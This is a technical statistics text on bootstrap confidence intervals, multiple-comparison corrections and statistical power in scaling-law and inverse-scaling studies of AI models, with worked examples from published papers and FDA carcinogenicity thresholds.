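|---|---|---|
| Questions | Item noise | Variation between training runs |
| Training runs at each size | Run noise | Item noise, unless questions are resampled too |
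| Model sizes | Nothing well defined, since nobody picked the sizes at random | Depends on which sizes happen to drop out |
| Residuals of a fitted curve | Scatter around the curve | Errors in the choice of curve |

### Resampling runs and questions together

Sellam and colleagues designed the Multi-Bootstrap for their 25 copies of BERT. It resamples training runs and questions at the same time, starting from a table of results with a row for each run and a column for each question.

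1. Draw as many rows as the table has, with replacement.
2. Draw as many columns as it has, with replacement, and use the same columns for every row.
3. Average the cells where the chosen rows and columns meet.
4. Repeat many times and look at the spread of the averages.

The variance of the average score is roughly the run variance divided by the number of runs, plus the question variance divided by the number of questions. There is also a smaller third term because runs differ in which questions they get right. If a researcher fine-tunes the same pretrained copies in two ways, the bootstrap draws the same copies for both, so a copy that happens to be strong raises both averages equally.

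In a scaling study, the researcher draws runs separately at each size, because runs at different sizes have nothing in common, but uses the same list of questions for all the models. With one run per size, every draw returns that same run, so the estimated run noise is exactly zero, and the software gives no warning.

Two runs per size are better but still too few for this method. Suppose again that the developer retrains the five models in the running example and the new runs score 63, 59, 61, 55 and 54 per cent. The slope through the averages of the old and new scores is −2.1 points per step. Resampling the two runs at each size gives a 95 per cent percentile interval from −2.4 to −1.8. If we instead assume that run noise is equal at every size, we can pool the five differences between runs and use the t distribution. This gives an interval from −3.1 to −1.1, about three times as wide.

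Part of the gap arises because resampling two values halves the variance on average. The rest comes from using percentiles instead of the t distribution, and from chance, because the largest difference between runs, 57 against 61, happened to be at the middle size, which has no influence on the slope. That difference therefore doesn't affect the bootstrap's estimate of uncertainty, whereas pooling includes it in the estimated noise at every size.

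### Why resampling model sizes fails

Many bootstrap programs resample rows of data. In a scaling study with one score per size, each row is a different model size, so these programs resample the model sizes.

| Sizes | Distinct resamples | Draws with at most two different sizes (per cent) | Draws without the largest model (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 78 | 30 |
| 4 | 35 | 34 | 32 |
| 5 | 126 | 10 | 33 |
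| 6 | 462 | 2 | 33 |
| 8 | 6,435 | 0.04 | 34 |

If a resample contains only two different points, a line fits it perfectly, and if it contains one point repeated four times, the slope can't be determined. A curve with three constants has this problem more often. With four sizes, 91 per cent of resamples contain three or fewer different points, which the curve can usually fit with no error. Drawing 10,000 resamples doesn't help, because only 35 different ones are possible.

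With four model sizes, the 95 per cent percentile interval for a slope excludes zero only when the scores are in perfect order. If the scores fall at every step up in size, every resample that has a slope slopes downwards, so the interval excludes zero. If one pair of models is out of order, the resamples that contain only those two models slope upwards. They make up more than 5 per cent of resamples, and the interval cuts off only 2.5 per cent at each end, so it includes zero. Noise alone produces a perfect rise or fall one time in 12, so the test has a false-positive rate of 8.3 per cent instead of the intended 5 per cent.

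With five sizes, a single reversed pair no longer has this effect. In the running example, the slope is upward only in draws that contain just the 1-billion and 3-billion models, and these make up 1 per cent of all draws. The 95 per cent bootstrap interval for the slope is −2.57 to −0.75 points per step. Ordinary regression gives a wider interval, −3.42 to −0.58.

Dropping sizes can also make an interval too wide. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) trained language models of 16 sizes, from 8 million to 930 million parameters, on simulated faulty hardware. For each rate of faults, they resampled the training runs 1,500 times and refitted their scaling law. They point out that the grid of sizes "is a design rather than a sample", so a resample without the largest models loses information that any real repetition of the study would have. They therefore call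 their intervals conservative.

McCourt and colleagues' main grid has 104 runs at each fault rate, four of them at the largest size, so fewer than 2 per cent of resamples would lack that size, compared with a third in the running example. Their intervals are conservative only about the resampling. They leave out uncertainty about the loss that an infinitely large model would reach, because every fit fixes that loss at 1.55.

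### Residuals, and why percentile intervals are too narrow

A residual bootstrap keeps all the sizes. The researcher fits a curve, calculates how far each score lies from it, and shuffles those distances among the sizes:

1. Fit the curve and record the residuals.
2. For each size, draw one residual at random, with replacement, and add it to the fitted value.
3. Refit the curve to the new scores.
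4. Repeat many times.

The straight line fitted to the running example has residuals of 0, 0, −1, 2 and −1 points. Resampling them gives a percentile interval of −2.7 to −1.3 for the slope, half as wide as the regression interval.

The interval is too narrow partly because a fitted line passes closer to the data than the true line does. If n points determine p constants, the standard deviation of the residuals is typically about √((n − p)/n) times that of the noise, or 0.77 times for a line through five points. The other cause is that a percentile interval makes no allowance for how poorly five points measure the noise. Regression does so through the t distribution, which with three degrees of freedom multiplies the standard error by 3.18 instead of 1.96. Together, the two effects reduce how often a nominal 95 per cent interval contains the true slope:

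| Points | Bootstrap standard error ÷ regression standard error | Intervals that contain the true slope (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 70 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 77 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 82 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 86 |

*For a straight line with normal noise, treating the spread of bootstrap slopes as normal.*

Multiplying the residuals by √(n/(n − p)) before resampling corrects the first problem. To correct the second, the researcher can use a critical value from the t distribution or a studentised bootstrap, which estimates the critical value from the data. Each resample then supplies both a slope and its standard error, and the researcher records

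t* = (resampled slope − original slope) / resampled standard error.

The percentiles of t* replace ±1.96 in the interval. When a resample happens to be very regular, its standard error is small and t* is large, so the interval becomes wider.

Resampling model sizes does not work even with studentising. In the running example, nearly a tenth of the resamples contain exactly two different sizes, and the slope of the line through them has a standard error of zero. This makes enough values of t* infinite in each direction that the 95 per cent interval covers every possible slope, which at least does not overstate the precision.

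In *M3*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a residual bootstrap on a model of stock-market orders. They trained five model sizes on four amounts of data and fitted a formula with five constants to the 20 resulting losses. The exponent for model size was 0.379, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.259 to 0.510 based on 2,000 resamples. They centred the residuals but describe no rescaling. In ordinary regression, an interval from centred residuals that were not rescaled would be about 80 per cent as wide as it should be.

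Zhang and colleagues' intervals can capture some of the variation between training runs, although they say the intervals don't, because each combination of size and data has only one loss. If run noise affects each of the 20 losses separately, it contributes to the residuals, so the bootstrap includes it, mixed with any misfit of the curve. But if a lucky start lowered all four losses for one model size, the fitted curve could shift toward them, and shuffling the residuals one at a time would break up any pattern that remained.

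Zhang and colleagues also removed each model size in turn and predicted its losses from the other four. The average error was 1.1 per cent for the smallest size and 0.4 to 0.7 per cent for the others. This check suits the study's design better than a bootstrap over sizes, because each prediction uses four distinct sizes and the missing one is always known.

Some researchers avoid the bootstrap. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025) calculates intervals from the estimated covariance of the fitted constants and a t critical value with n − p degrees of freedom. It predicts that one image-and-text model, trained on 12.8 billion examples, would classify 79.6 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, with an interval from 78.8 to 80.4. An earlier study had measured 79.2 per cent.

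The interval accounts for uncertainty in the height of the curve but not for the scatter of a single new model around it, so it should miss new measurements more than 5 per cent of the time. The t critical value makes the interval much wider when data are scarce. The curve has four constants, so fitting it to five points would leave one degree of freedom and a critical value of 12.7.

### Random signs

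Shuffling residuals assumes that noise is the same at every model size. The wild bootstrap drops this assumption. It keeps each residual at its own model size and multiplies it by a random weight, usually +1 or −1 with equal probability, so sizes with noisier results stay noisier in every resample.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, used this method for small transformers trained on text and on random walks through networks. They fitted a power law with a floor, flipped the signs of the residuals at random 4,000 times, and refitted the curve each time. They applied the BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) correction, which changes the percentiles used for the interval if the resampled estimates are off-centre or lopsided. The correction for being off-centre depends on the share of resampled estimates that fall below the original estimate. The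 adjustment for lopsidedness is estimated by refitting with one observation left out at a time.

Such a correction is limited to the values that the bootstrap produced. In the running example, two residuals are zero and a third belongs to the middle size, so the signs of only two residuals affect the slope. The wild bootstrap therefore produces only three slopes, −2.4, −2.0 and −1.6. Whatever percentiles the researcher chooses, the interval can't extend below −2.4 or above −1.6.

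Here are the 95 per cent intervals for that slope side by side:

| Method | Interval (points per step) |
|---|---|
| Regression with the t distribution | −3.42 to −0.58 |
| Resampling model sizes | −2.57 to −0.75 |
| Resampling residuals | −2.70 to −1.30 |
| Random signs | −2.40 to −1.60 |

*The three bootstraps use percentile intervals without rescaling.*

A large number of bootstrap draws can obscure how little information the data contain. Five points have 2⁵ = 32 sign patterns, so 4,000 draws would repeat each one about 125 times. Eight points still have only 256 patterns.

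To test for a trend with this method, the researcher measures residuals from a flat line instead of the fitted one, tries every combination of sign flips, and counts how many give a slope at least as steep as the observed one in either direction. Keeping every sign reproduces the observed slope and flipping every sign reverses its direction, so at least two combinations always count. Five points have 32 combinations, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/32, or 0.0625. When the five sizes are equally spaced, the sign of the middle residual doesn't affect the slope, so the minimum rises to 4/32, or 0.125.

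The running example does even worse, with a p-value of 8/32, or 0.25. The 3-billion-parameter model scores exactly the average of 58 per cent, so its residual from a flat line is zero and its sign doesn't matter either. Shuffling the same five scores gave a p-value of 0.033, and ordinary regression gave 0.021.

Economists have studied this problem closely because their data often come in a few clusters, such as states or schools. The 2,500 answers in the running example also form clusters, one for each trained model. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, simulated data with between five and thirty clusters and found that standard tests rejected true null hypotheses too often. A wild bootstrap that gives all the observations in a cluster the same sign, and compares t-statistics instead of slopes, could reduce a false-positive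 rate of 10 per cent to the intended 5.

Webb (2014), in *Reworking Wild Bootstrap Based Inference for Clustered Errors*, found that the existing bootstraps did poorly with fewer than eleven clusters. One reason is that the p-value is ambiguous when there are so few sign patterns. With five clusters, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625 if ties with the observed result count and zero if they don't. Webb proposed six equally likely weights, ±√0.5, ±1 and ±√1.5, which give 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations for five clusters.

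With these weights, the p-value for the slope in the running example falls from 0.25 to 0.13. The data are the same, so the drop comes from the choice of weights, which is arbitrary. Using more weights lets the p-value take more distinct values, but it adds no evidence about a sixth model.

### Subsamples and the Chinchilla replication

Another common method draws part of the data without replacement. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026) fitted a scaling law to more than 1,000 losses from models that pass text through the same layers several times. It then refitted the law to 100 random subsamples, each with 90 per cent of the data, and reported the 5th to 95th percentiles as bootstrap confidence intervals.

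Any two such subsamples are nearly identical, so their results hardly differ. For a simple mean, if each subsample contains a fraction f of the data, the standard deviation across subsamples is

√((1 − f)/f) × standard error,

which is a third of the standard error when f is 0.9. The researcher has to multiply the spread by three, and Chen and colleagues mention no such step. One of their constants measures how much extra experts increase the benefit of repeated passes. Its reported interval is 0.318 to 0.335, and tripling the distances from the estimate gives about 0.30 to 0.35.

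Even the wider interval is calculated as if each loss were a separate piece of evidence. Chen and colleagues describe a grid of 450 combinations of settings, so some combinations must supply several losses, probably from different points in the same training run. The grid includes only three model sizes, of 0.3, 0.6 and 1 billion active parameters. Yet for a memory budget of 10 gigabytes, the interval for the best size is 1.6 to 1.6 billion, a size not in the fitted data. This interval shows that the formula gives the same answer when a tenth of the data is left out, but the answer could still be wrong.

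The best-known warning about such intervals concerns Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind built in 2022. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) asked how a developer should divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training data. One of their three methods fitted the formula

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ,

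where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fit implied that the best model size grows as computation raised to a power of about 0.45. By refitting to 80 per cent of the data 100 times, they obtained an 80 per cent interval for this power from 0.454 to 0.455.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the result without the original data, using about 240 of the points reconstructed from a published plot. Their best fit had a β of 0.37, with a standard error of about 0.02 from 4,000 bootstrap resamples. The original value was 0.28, about four standard errors away. They calculated that an interval as narrow as the published one would require more than 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind probably did fewer than 500.

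By those figures, the interval was about 35 times too narrow. Drawing 80 per cent subsamples without rescaling would explain only a factor of two. The main cause was that the fitting program stopped before it reached the best fit. It stopped early on the subsamples too, at nearly the same estimates each time. After the correction, this method agreed with DeepMind's other two, which had found that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate.

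A bootstrap can't reveal an error that every resample repeats, such as one caused by the researcher's choice of model or fitting range. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, measured how quickly text becomes more predictable as a model sees more of the preceding words. For a collection of short stories, the exponent was 0.325, with a bootstrap error of 0.003. They estimated that other model types and fitting ranges gave exponents from 0.31 to 0.34, which is 0.015 either side of the original estimate, or five times the bootstrap error. Barkeshli and colleagues also found that their constants were sensitive to the range of data they fitted, and note that their bootstrap intervals don't include this sensitivity.

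A bootstrap interval can miss the effect of selection in the same way. Barkeshli and colleagues trained three models with each configuration and kept only the best. If run noise is normal, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean loss, and its standard deviation is about a quarter smaller than a single run's. This bias doesn't distort the trend if run noise is equal at every size. Otherwise, it lowers the loss most at the noisiest sizes, which tilts the trend in every resample.

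An interval can also be valid for a narrower question than readers expect. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues, 2026) fitted four formulas to short training runs of image models and tested how well each predicted longer ones. For each data set, it resampled the 10 to 24 test results 10,000 times while keeping the fitted formulas fixed. On satellite images, the paper's own formula had an average error of 0.93 percentage points (interval 0.56 to 1.37), compared with 1.16 (interval 0.92 to 1.42) for the simplest alternative.

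They state that these intervals exclude uncertainty from training seeds and from fitting the formulas. All their models used one seed, and runs of different lengths often shared the same early training, so the test results are not fully independent. The overlap between the two intervals doesn't show which formula is better, because both formulas were evaluated on the same tests. Barseghyan and colleagues used identical resamples for all the formulas, so they could easily have calculated an interval for the difference in error, which would have been more informative.

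### How often does each shape appear?

Resampling questions is the most dependable use of the bootstrap in a small scaling study, because there are usually hundreds of them. For the running example:

1. Draw 500 questions with replacement from the 500 on the test.
2. Rescore all five models on that same list.
3. Record the slope and the shape of the new plot.
4. Repeat several thousand times.

The shared list preserves the correlation between the models' answers. If several questions come from one passage or template, the researcher should draw whole passages or templates.

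The running example has no record of individual answers, but we can calculate the approximate result by assuming a correlation of 0.5 between any two models and normal noise:

| Shape of the resampled plot | Share of resamples (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Falls at every step | 20 |
| U-shaped | 1 |
| Inverted U | 6 |
| Rises at every step | 0 |
| Changes direction two or three times | 73 |

The slope is negative in more than 99.99 per cent of resamples, so item noise casts little doubt on the direction of the trend across these five models. The shape is far less stable, since only about half the resamples repeat the original sequence of two falls, a rise and a fall.

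The bootstrap treats the plotted scores as the true ones and adds noise to them a second time, so these shares estimate how often each shape would appear in another test if the first test had been exactly right. They are not the probabilities that each shape is true, which also depend on how plausible each shape was before the test.

The shares would be probabilities for someone who, before seeing the data, considered every ordering of the true scores equally likely. That person would have started at 1 in 120 for a fall at every step and 75 per cent for a zigzag. The data raise the first figure 24-fold, to 20 per cent, and leave the second almost unchanged. Someone who instead considered a steady fall and a zigzag equally likely at the start, and ruled out all other shapes, would end at about 96 per cent for the steady fall.

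Adding questions doesn't always stabilize the share of resamples in which the larger model scores lower. If the 1-billion and 3-billion models have exactly the same true accuracy, that share on a long test is about equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100 per cent, and ten times as many questions would not change that.

The shares also don't account for how much scores would vary if the models were retrained. To include this variation, the researcher can add random noise to each resampled score, with its size estimated from repeated training runs elsewhere. With a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the slope in the running example is still negative in 99.4 per cent of resamples, and with 4 points it is negative in 93 per cent.

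## How should the standard rise when many tasks and families are searched?

A p-value of 0.05 is much weaker evidence if it is the best of a hundred than if it comes from the only test a researcher ran. The Inverse Scaling Prize received 99 submissions, each with a plot for four sizes of GPT-3. If size had no effect on any task, four noisy scores would fall at every step one time in 24, so about four of the 99 tasks would show a perfect decline by chance. The contest asked only for an "approximately monotonic" decline. If that allows one pair of neighbouring sizes to be out of order, 16 or 17 tasks would qualify by chance.

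### How many tasks did the Prize really search?

The true number of tasks tried is unknown and probably well above 99. Entrants ran their tasks on GPT-3 before submitting them, in a notebook the organisers supplied. McKenzie and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's $18 of free credit covered several evaluations of even a large data set, and they gave more to entrants who asked. An entrant could therefore test an idea, look at the plot, and then change or drop the idea. Someone who tries ten tasks on which size has no effect has a 35 per cent chance of seeing at least one perfect decline.

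These figures are only a rough guide. Larger models do better on most tasks, so a randomly chosen task should show a decline less often than pure noise would. Entrants also had to explain why they expected inverse scaling. But we still don't know how many ideas they abandoned, and no formula can correct for an unknown number of tests.

The organisers addressed this by running the submissions on Anthropic's models and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, which entrants couldn't use. If performance on a task had declined on GPT-3 only by luck, the chance of a perfect decline on Chinchilla would again be one in 24. Reviewers also considered whether the trend would reappear if someone rebuilt the task from its description, since an entrant might have kept only the questions that produced a decline.

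This protection was incomplete. A winning task needed to show inverse scaling on only some of the private models. If a task could qualify on just one of the three pretrained private families, with one out-of-order pair allowed, noise would still produce about three winners from 99 submissions, nearly all of them on Chinchilla, which has only four sizes. The organisers also sent first-round entrants their results on the private models and let them revise their tasks for the second round, so the private models were no longer a fresh test of those revised tasks.

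Chance is still unlikely to explain the 11 winning tasks as a group, because performance on most of them declined with scale in the majority of the model families tested. PaLM was a stricter check, since nobody could have adjusted a task to suit it. Only four of the 11 tasks still showed inverse scaling on PaLM, but PaLM also included larger models, which may account for some of the difference.

### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

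When a researcher knows the number of tests, m, the simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which replaces the 0.05 threshold with 0.05/m. This keeps the chance of any false positives at or below 5 per cent, however the tests are related. For 99 tasks the threshold is about 0.0005. A test that uses only the order of the scores needs at least seven model sizes to meet this threshold, because with six even a perfect decline has a two-sided p-value of 0.0028.

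In the running example, the regression p-value of 0.021 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for two tasks, but not for three. The Cochran-Armitage p-value of 0.004 would remain significant after a correction for about a dozen tasks.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among all the findings declared significant:

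1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with k × 0.05/m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is at or below this cut-off, and declare that result and all those with smaller p-values significant.

Suppose the developer of the running example tested the same five models on ten tasks, and the Cochran-Armitage test gave these p-values:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off |
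|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 (running example) | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 to 10 | above 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.030 to 0.050 |

Five results are significant without correction, four with Benjamini-Hochberg and two with Bonferroni. The result with the third-smallest p-value misses its own Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off but still counts as significant under that method, because the result with the fourth-smallest p-value meets its cut-off.

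Neither method corrects p-values that are too small to begin with. Tests on individual answers can produce such p-values because they ignore variation between training runs. If that variation has a standard deviation of 2 points and size has no effect on any of 99 tasks, Page's test on 500 questions would still produce about three significant trends at the Bonferroni threshold. The correction is meant to keep the expected number of false trends at or below 0.05.

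### 10,434 comparisons of vision-language models

Saxena and colleagues compared every pair of models within four families on every question type with at least 20 questions, for a total of 10,434 comparisons. They counted a comparison as inverse scaling if the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly than the larger one, and 375 comparisons met this definition.

For each case they calculated a one-sided p-value with McNemar's exact test, which uses only the questions on which the two models disagree. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss. When the smaller model wins on b of these questions and the larger on c, the p-value is the chance of at least b heads in b + c tosses. On the jigsaw task, Qwen's 4-billion-parameter model beat the 30-billion one on 45 questions and lost on 9, for a p-value of 0.0000004. In the running example, the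 smallest and largest models split 125 disagreements 85 to 40, for a p-value of about 0.00004.

The threshold of five questions is easy to reach by luck. If two equally good models disagree on 26 questions, the smaller one leads by at least five 16 per cent of the time. The number of cases shrinks quickly as the standard rises:

| Standard | Cases that pass | p-value cut-off | Most false positives to expect if all pairs were equally good |
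|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of five questions | 375 | – | – |
| No correction | 133 | 0.05 | 522 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg over the 375 cases | 54 | 0.0072 | 75 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg over all 10,434 comparisons | 16 | 0.00008 | 0.8 |
| Bonferroni over all 10,434 comparisons | 10 | 0.000005 | 0.05 |

*The first four counts are from Saxena and colleagues. The Bonferroni count and the last two columns follow from their published data.*

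The last column overstates the number of false positives, because the two models in most pairs were not equally good. The larger model was ahead in 75 per cent of the comparisons. Even if the models were equally good in only a quarter of the pairs, chance could produce up to 130 p-values below 0.05, so the 133 uncorrected results are little evidence of real differences.

Correcting over the 375 reported cases is not enough, because the researchers chose those cases for their favourable results. It is like running 10,434 tests and correcting only for the 375 most promising. Saxena and colleagues call their p-values exploratory, warn that choosing cases from the same data biases those values, and note that many of the comparisons overlap. They also applied the mirror-image test with the full correction, and the larger model was significantly better in 2,478 comparisons, against 16 for the smaller.

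Overlap also weakens the evidence from the 16 cases, which cover only nine combinations of model family and question type. Four of them involve the same model, InternVL's 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts, and the same task, picking the real photograph out of four images. When the researchers repeated the test, that model scored 2.3 per cent, while the 2-billion-parameter model scored 23.5 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. These four cases therefore show one model doing much worse than chance rather than a trend with size. In eight of the 16 cases, the "larger" model has less than twice as many active parameters as the smaller one.

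The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence, but overlapping comparisons may not meet either condition. A version that is valid under any dependence divides every cut-off by about 9.8 for this many tests and leaves the same ten cases as Bonferroni.

The researchers also reran six of their ten strongest cases with identical prompts on different hardware. The smaller model's lead changed by up to 11 questions, more than twice the threshold for reporting a case. But the average lead was 31.5 questions both times, so the strongest cases are not artefacts of a single run. The 183 cases with leads of only five to seven questions are much less reliable.

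### Measuring an effect on questions chosen to show it

Researchers can also search within a single benchmark. If they pick the questions that large models get wrong and small models get right, and then report how much better the small models do on those questions, the argument is circular.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose ten small models each have a 55 per cent chance of answering any question correctly and four large models each have a 65 per cent chance, with all answers independent. Although the large models are better on every question, the small models' average will be more than five points higher by luck on 28 per cent of the questions. Their average lead on those questions will be 25 points.

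*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 questions from five benchmarks. It labelled a question "inverse scaling" if small models (up to 10 billion parameters) averaged more than five points above large ones (at least 70 billion). This selected 115 questions, or 7.7 per cent, with an average gap of 28.4 points. The study then used the same answers to test whether the gap was significant, and found p-values below 0.001 on every benchmark.

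The selection rule guarantees a gap, so these p-values are meaningless. Hakim also treats all 115 gaps being positive as a sign of systematic decline, but the rule excluded any question with a negative gap. Large models did better by the same margin on 715 questions.

The study took some precautions. The five-point threshold excludes the smallest gaps, but as the example shows, many chance gaps are larger. The checks for memorised questions address a different problem. The paper also considers a Bonferroni correction for 18 statistical tests, which does not account for the search through 1,485 questions. It reports that all its main tests would remain significant after this correction, but the p-value for the effect of shorter answers on one benchmark, BoolQ, is 0.0037, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.0028. The study set aside no questions or models for a fresh test.

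Hakim's main conclusion is that large models fail these questions because they write too much. When the prompt asked seven of the models for brief answers, the four large ones improved from 40 to 67 per cent on the selected questions, while the three small ones lost about 3 points. Hakim takes this difference as evidence that length causes the errors. But almost any change of prompt would tend to have a similar effect through regression to the mean, because the questions were ones on which large models had done unusually badly and small models unusually well. Hakim also acknowledges choosing the large models partly because they showed the problem strongly.

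Brevity may still help, and an improvement of 26 points is large. To find out how much of the improvement is real, the researcher could ask for brief answers on all 1,485 questions, or compare the brief prompt with one that changes the wording but not the length. To test the original claim, the researcher could select questions using some of the models and measure the gap on other models.

Regression to the mean also complicates a follow-up test by Saxena and colleagues. They repeated all 375 cases, this time asking the models to reason step by step. The smaller model's median lead fell from eight questions to zero. Its lead still met the threshold in 96 cases, while the larger model led by at least five questions in 101. Reasoning probably explains part of this change, but because the cases were chosen for their large leads, those leads would have shrunk under many other prompts too.

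### Replication across families

A sign test is a simple way to combine results from several families. If size has no effect, the trend in each family is equally likely to go up or down. Four declines out of four have a probability of 1/16, or 0.063, so a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level needs five out of five, which has a probability of 1/32, or 0.031. If one family doesn't decline, the test needs seven declines out of eight. The family in which the researcher first noticed the trend doesn't count, because it was selected for showing that trend. In the Prize, a decline in all three private pretrained families would have a p-value of 1/8, though a test that used the order of the scores within each family could be much stronger.

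Saxena and colleagues offer the 13 question types that replicate in at least three of their four families as evidence that the pattern is systematic. But a family counts if any of its pairs of models meets the threshold, and InternVL has 28 pairs, while Molmo 2 has one. InternVL has at least one qualifying pair on 76 of the 222 question types, Qwen on 54, Gemma on 21 and Molmo on 20. If each family's qualifying question types were drawn at random from the 222, about four would qualify in three or more families, compared with the 13 observed.

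Thirteen is well above four, but inverse scaling may not account for the whole excess. In every family, a lead of five questions is more likely by chance on a type with 400 questions than on one with 20. The agreement also weakens under stricter standards. With a lead of ten questions, only four types replicate in three families, and with a lead of 20, none do. After the full Benjamini-Hochberg correction, only the jigsaw task has a significant case in more than one family.

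Families are also less independent than a sign test assumes. Three of the four process images with versions of the same component, SigLIP. All four answered the same questions, so a wrong answer key could make the better models look worse in every family. Three authors checked 127 questions that a smaller model had got right and a larger one wrong, deliberately including extra questions that AI judges had flagged. They judged 16 per cent of the 127 to be ambiguous or to have a bad answer key. A second set of questions testing the same skill would guard against such errors better than a fifth family tested on the old set.

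### Metrics, prompts and size ranges

A researcher with one task and one family can still run many tests. For example, three metrics, two prompts and two size ranges make 12 possible analyses. If they were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5 per cent level would be 46 per cent. Analyses of the same models are usually positively correlated, which lowers the chance, but it can still be far above 5 per cent.

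Some metrics can produce an apparent decline even without noise. The Prize offered one that measured how much changing the prompt, for example by naming a different demographic group, affected a model's preference between two answers. McKenzie and colleagues realised that if models improve with size on both prompts, but faster on one, the difference grows and can look like inverse scaling. They required entrants who used this metric to run control experiments, and none of the winners used it.

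Prompts matter just as much. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the prompt turned inverse scaling into U-shaped or positive scaling on most of the winning tasks, but lowered the score of every model they tried on Sig Figs. In the vision-language study, Qwen's 4-billion-parameter model beat the 32-billion one by 30 questions on the jigsaw task, but by only nine when the order of the answer options was reversed.

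How often inverse scaling appears depends on which model sizes are compared. Saxena and colleagues found it in 3.6 per cent of all comparisons, but in only nine of 666 (1.4 per cent) when they compared just the smallest and largest models in each of the three families with more than two sizes.

Preregistration limits this freedom. Before seeing any scores, the researcher publishes the tasks, models, metric, prompt, expected direction, statistical test and number of tests to correct for. Anyone can already test released models, so readers may suspect that the researcher looked at the scores first. Making a prediction about an unreleased family avoids this problem. Researchers can still run other analyses, as long as they label them exploratory and report how many they ran.

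### Thresholds in animal cancer studies

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. To find out whether a new drug causes cancer, companies usually give it to rats and mice at several doses for about two years, then examine the animals for many types of tumour. A standard submission covers both sexes of both species, with about 50 animals in each of four dose groups, including the controls. With so many tumour types, some are bound to be more common at higher doses by chance.

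The US Food and Drug Administration sets out explicit thresholds in the FDA's *Statistical Aspects of the Design, Analysis, and Interpretation of Chronic Rodent Carcinogenicity* (2001):

| Type of tumour | Trend across doses | Highest dose against controls |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Rare (found in 1 per cent of untreated animals or fewer) | 0.025 | 0.05 |

The aim is a false-positive rate of about 10 per cent for the whole submission, counting a drug as positive if any tumour type shows a significant increase in any of the four combinations of species and sex. Roughly, 21 independent tests at the 0.005 level would give that rate. Rare tumours get a looser threshold because a cluster of them is unlikely to arise by chance. If the company pairs a single two-year study with a shorter one that rarely gives false positives, the trend thresholds double to 0.01 for common tumours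 and 0.05 for rare ones. The FDA still lists the document as a draft with non-binding recommendations.

By the standard for common tumours, a perfect decline across five model sizes would not be significant from its order alone (one-sided p = 0.0083), but a perfect decline across six would be (p = 0.0014). The running example would pass with the Cochran-Armitage test (p = 0.002) but fail with regression (p = 0.01), and regression is the more relevant test for a claim about the training recipe. A search over 99 tasks would need an even stricter threshold, about 0.001 per task, to keep the overall false-positive rate at 10 per cent.

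The FDA based its thresholds on simulations and records of untreated animals. Its statisticians had previously used the thresholds for two-group comparisons in trend tests as well, and found that this roughly doubled the overall false-positive rate.

Scaling researchers could calibrate their searches in a similar way, using repeated training runs at one size. Van der Wal and colleagues' Pythia models include ten runs at each of five sizes. A researcher could take five runs of the same size, label them as five different sizes, and put them through the whole search, including any choice of metric or prompt. Any trend that appeared would be false, so repeating this with different labels would show how strict the threshold needs to be. Unlike a correction based on the number of questions, this would account for variation between training runs, although larger models might vary by a different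 amount.

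## How many model sizes, seeds and test items are enough?

The answer depends on how small a trend the researcher wants to detect. For a straight line fitted to scores against the logarithm of model size,

standard error of the slope = σ / √Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²,

where σ is the noise in one score, xⱼ is the position of the j-th model on the logarithmic axis, and x̄ is the average position. In the running example, the models lie −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 steps from the centre, and the squares of these distances add up to 10. If σ is 2.2 points, the item noise on 500 questions, the standard error is 0.70 points per step.

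Halving the noise or doubling the range of model sizes on the logarithmic axis halves the standard error of the slope. Achieving the same reduction by adding runs would take four times as many. Adding sizes within the same range helps less, because models near the centre have little influence on the slope. Going from five sizes to eight reduces the standard error by only 15 per cent.

### The penalty for few sizes

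Extra sizes bring a second benefit, which is a better estimate of the noise. When that estimate comes from the scatter around the line, the slope has to exceed a critical value of t that rises steeply as sizes become few:

| Model sizes | Critical t (two-sided 5 per cent) | True slope needed for 80 per cent power (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.30 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 3.18 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 2.78 | 3.8 |
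| 8 | 2.45 | 3.4 |
| Noise known in advance | 1.96 | 2.8 |

With noise of 2.2 points, the running example's design has 80 per cent power only if the true decline is at least about 3.0 points per step, or 12 points from the smallest model to the largest. If the true decline were 2 points per step, as observed, the regression would be significant only half the time.

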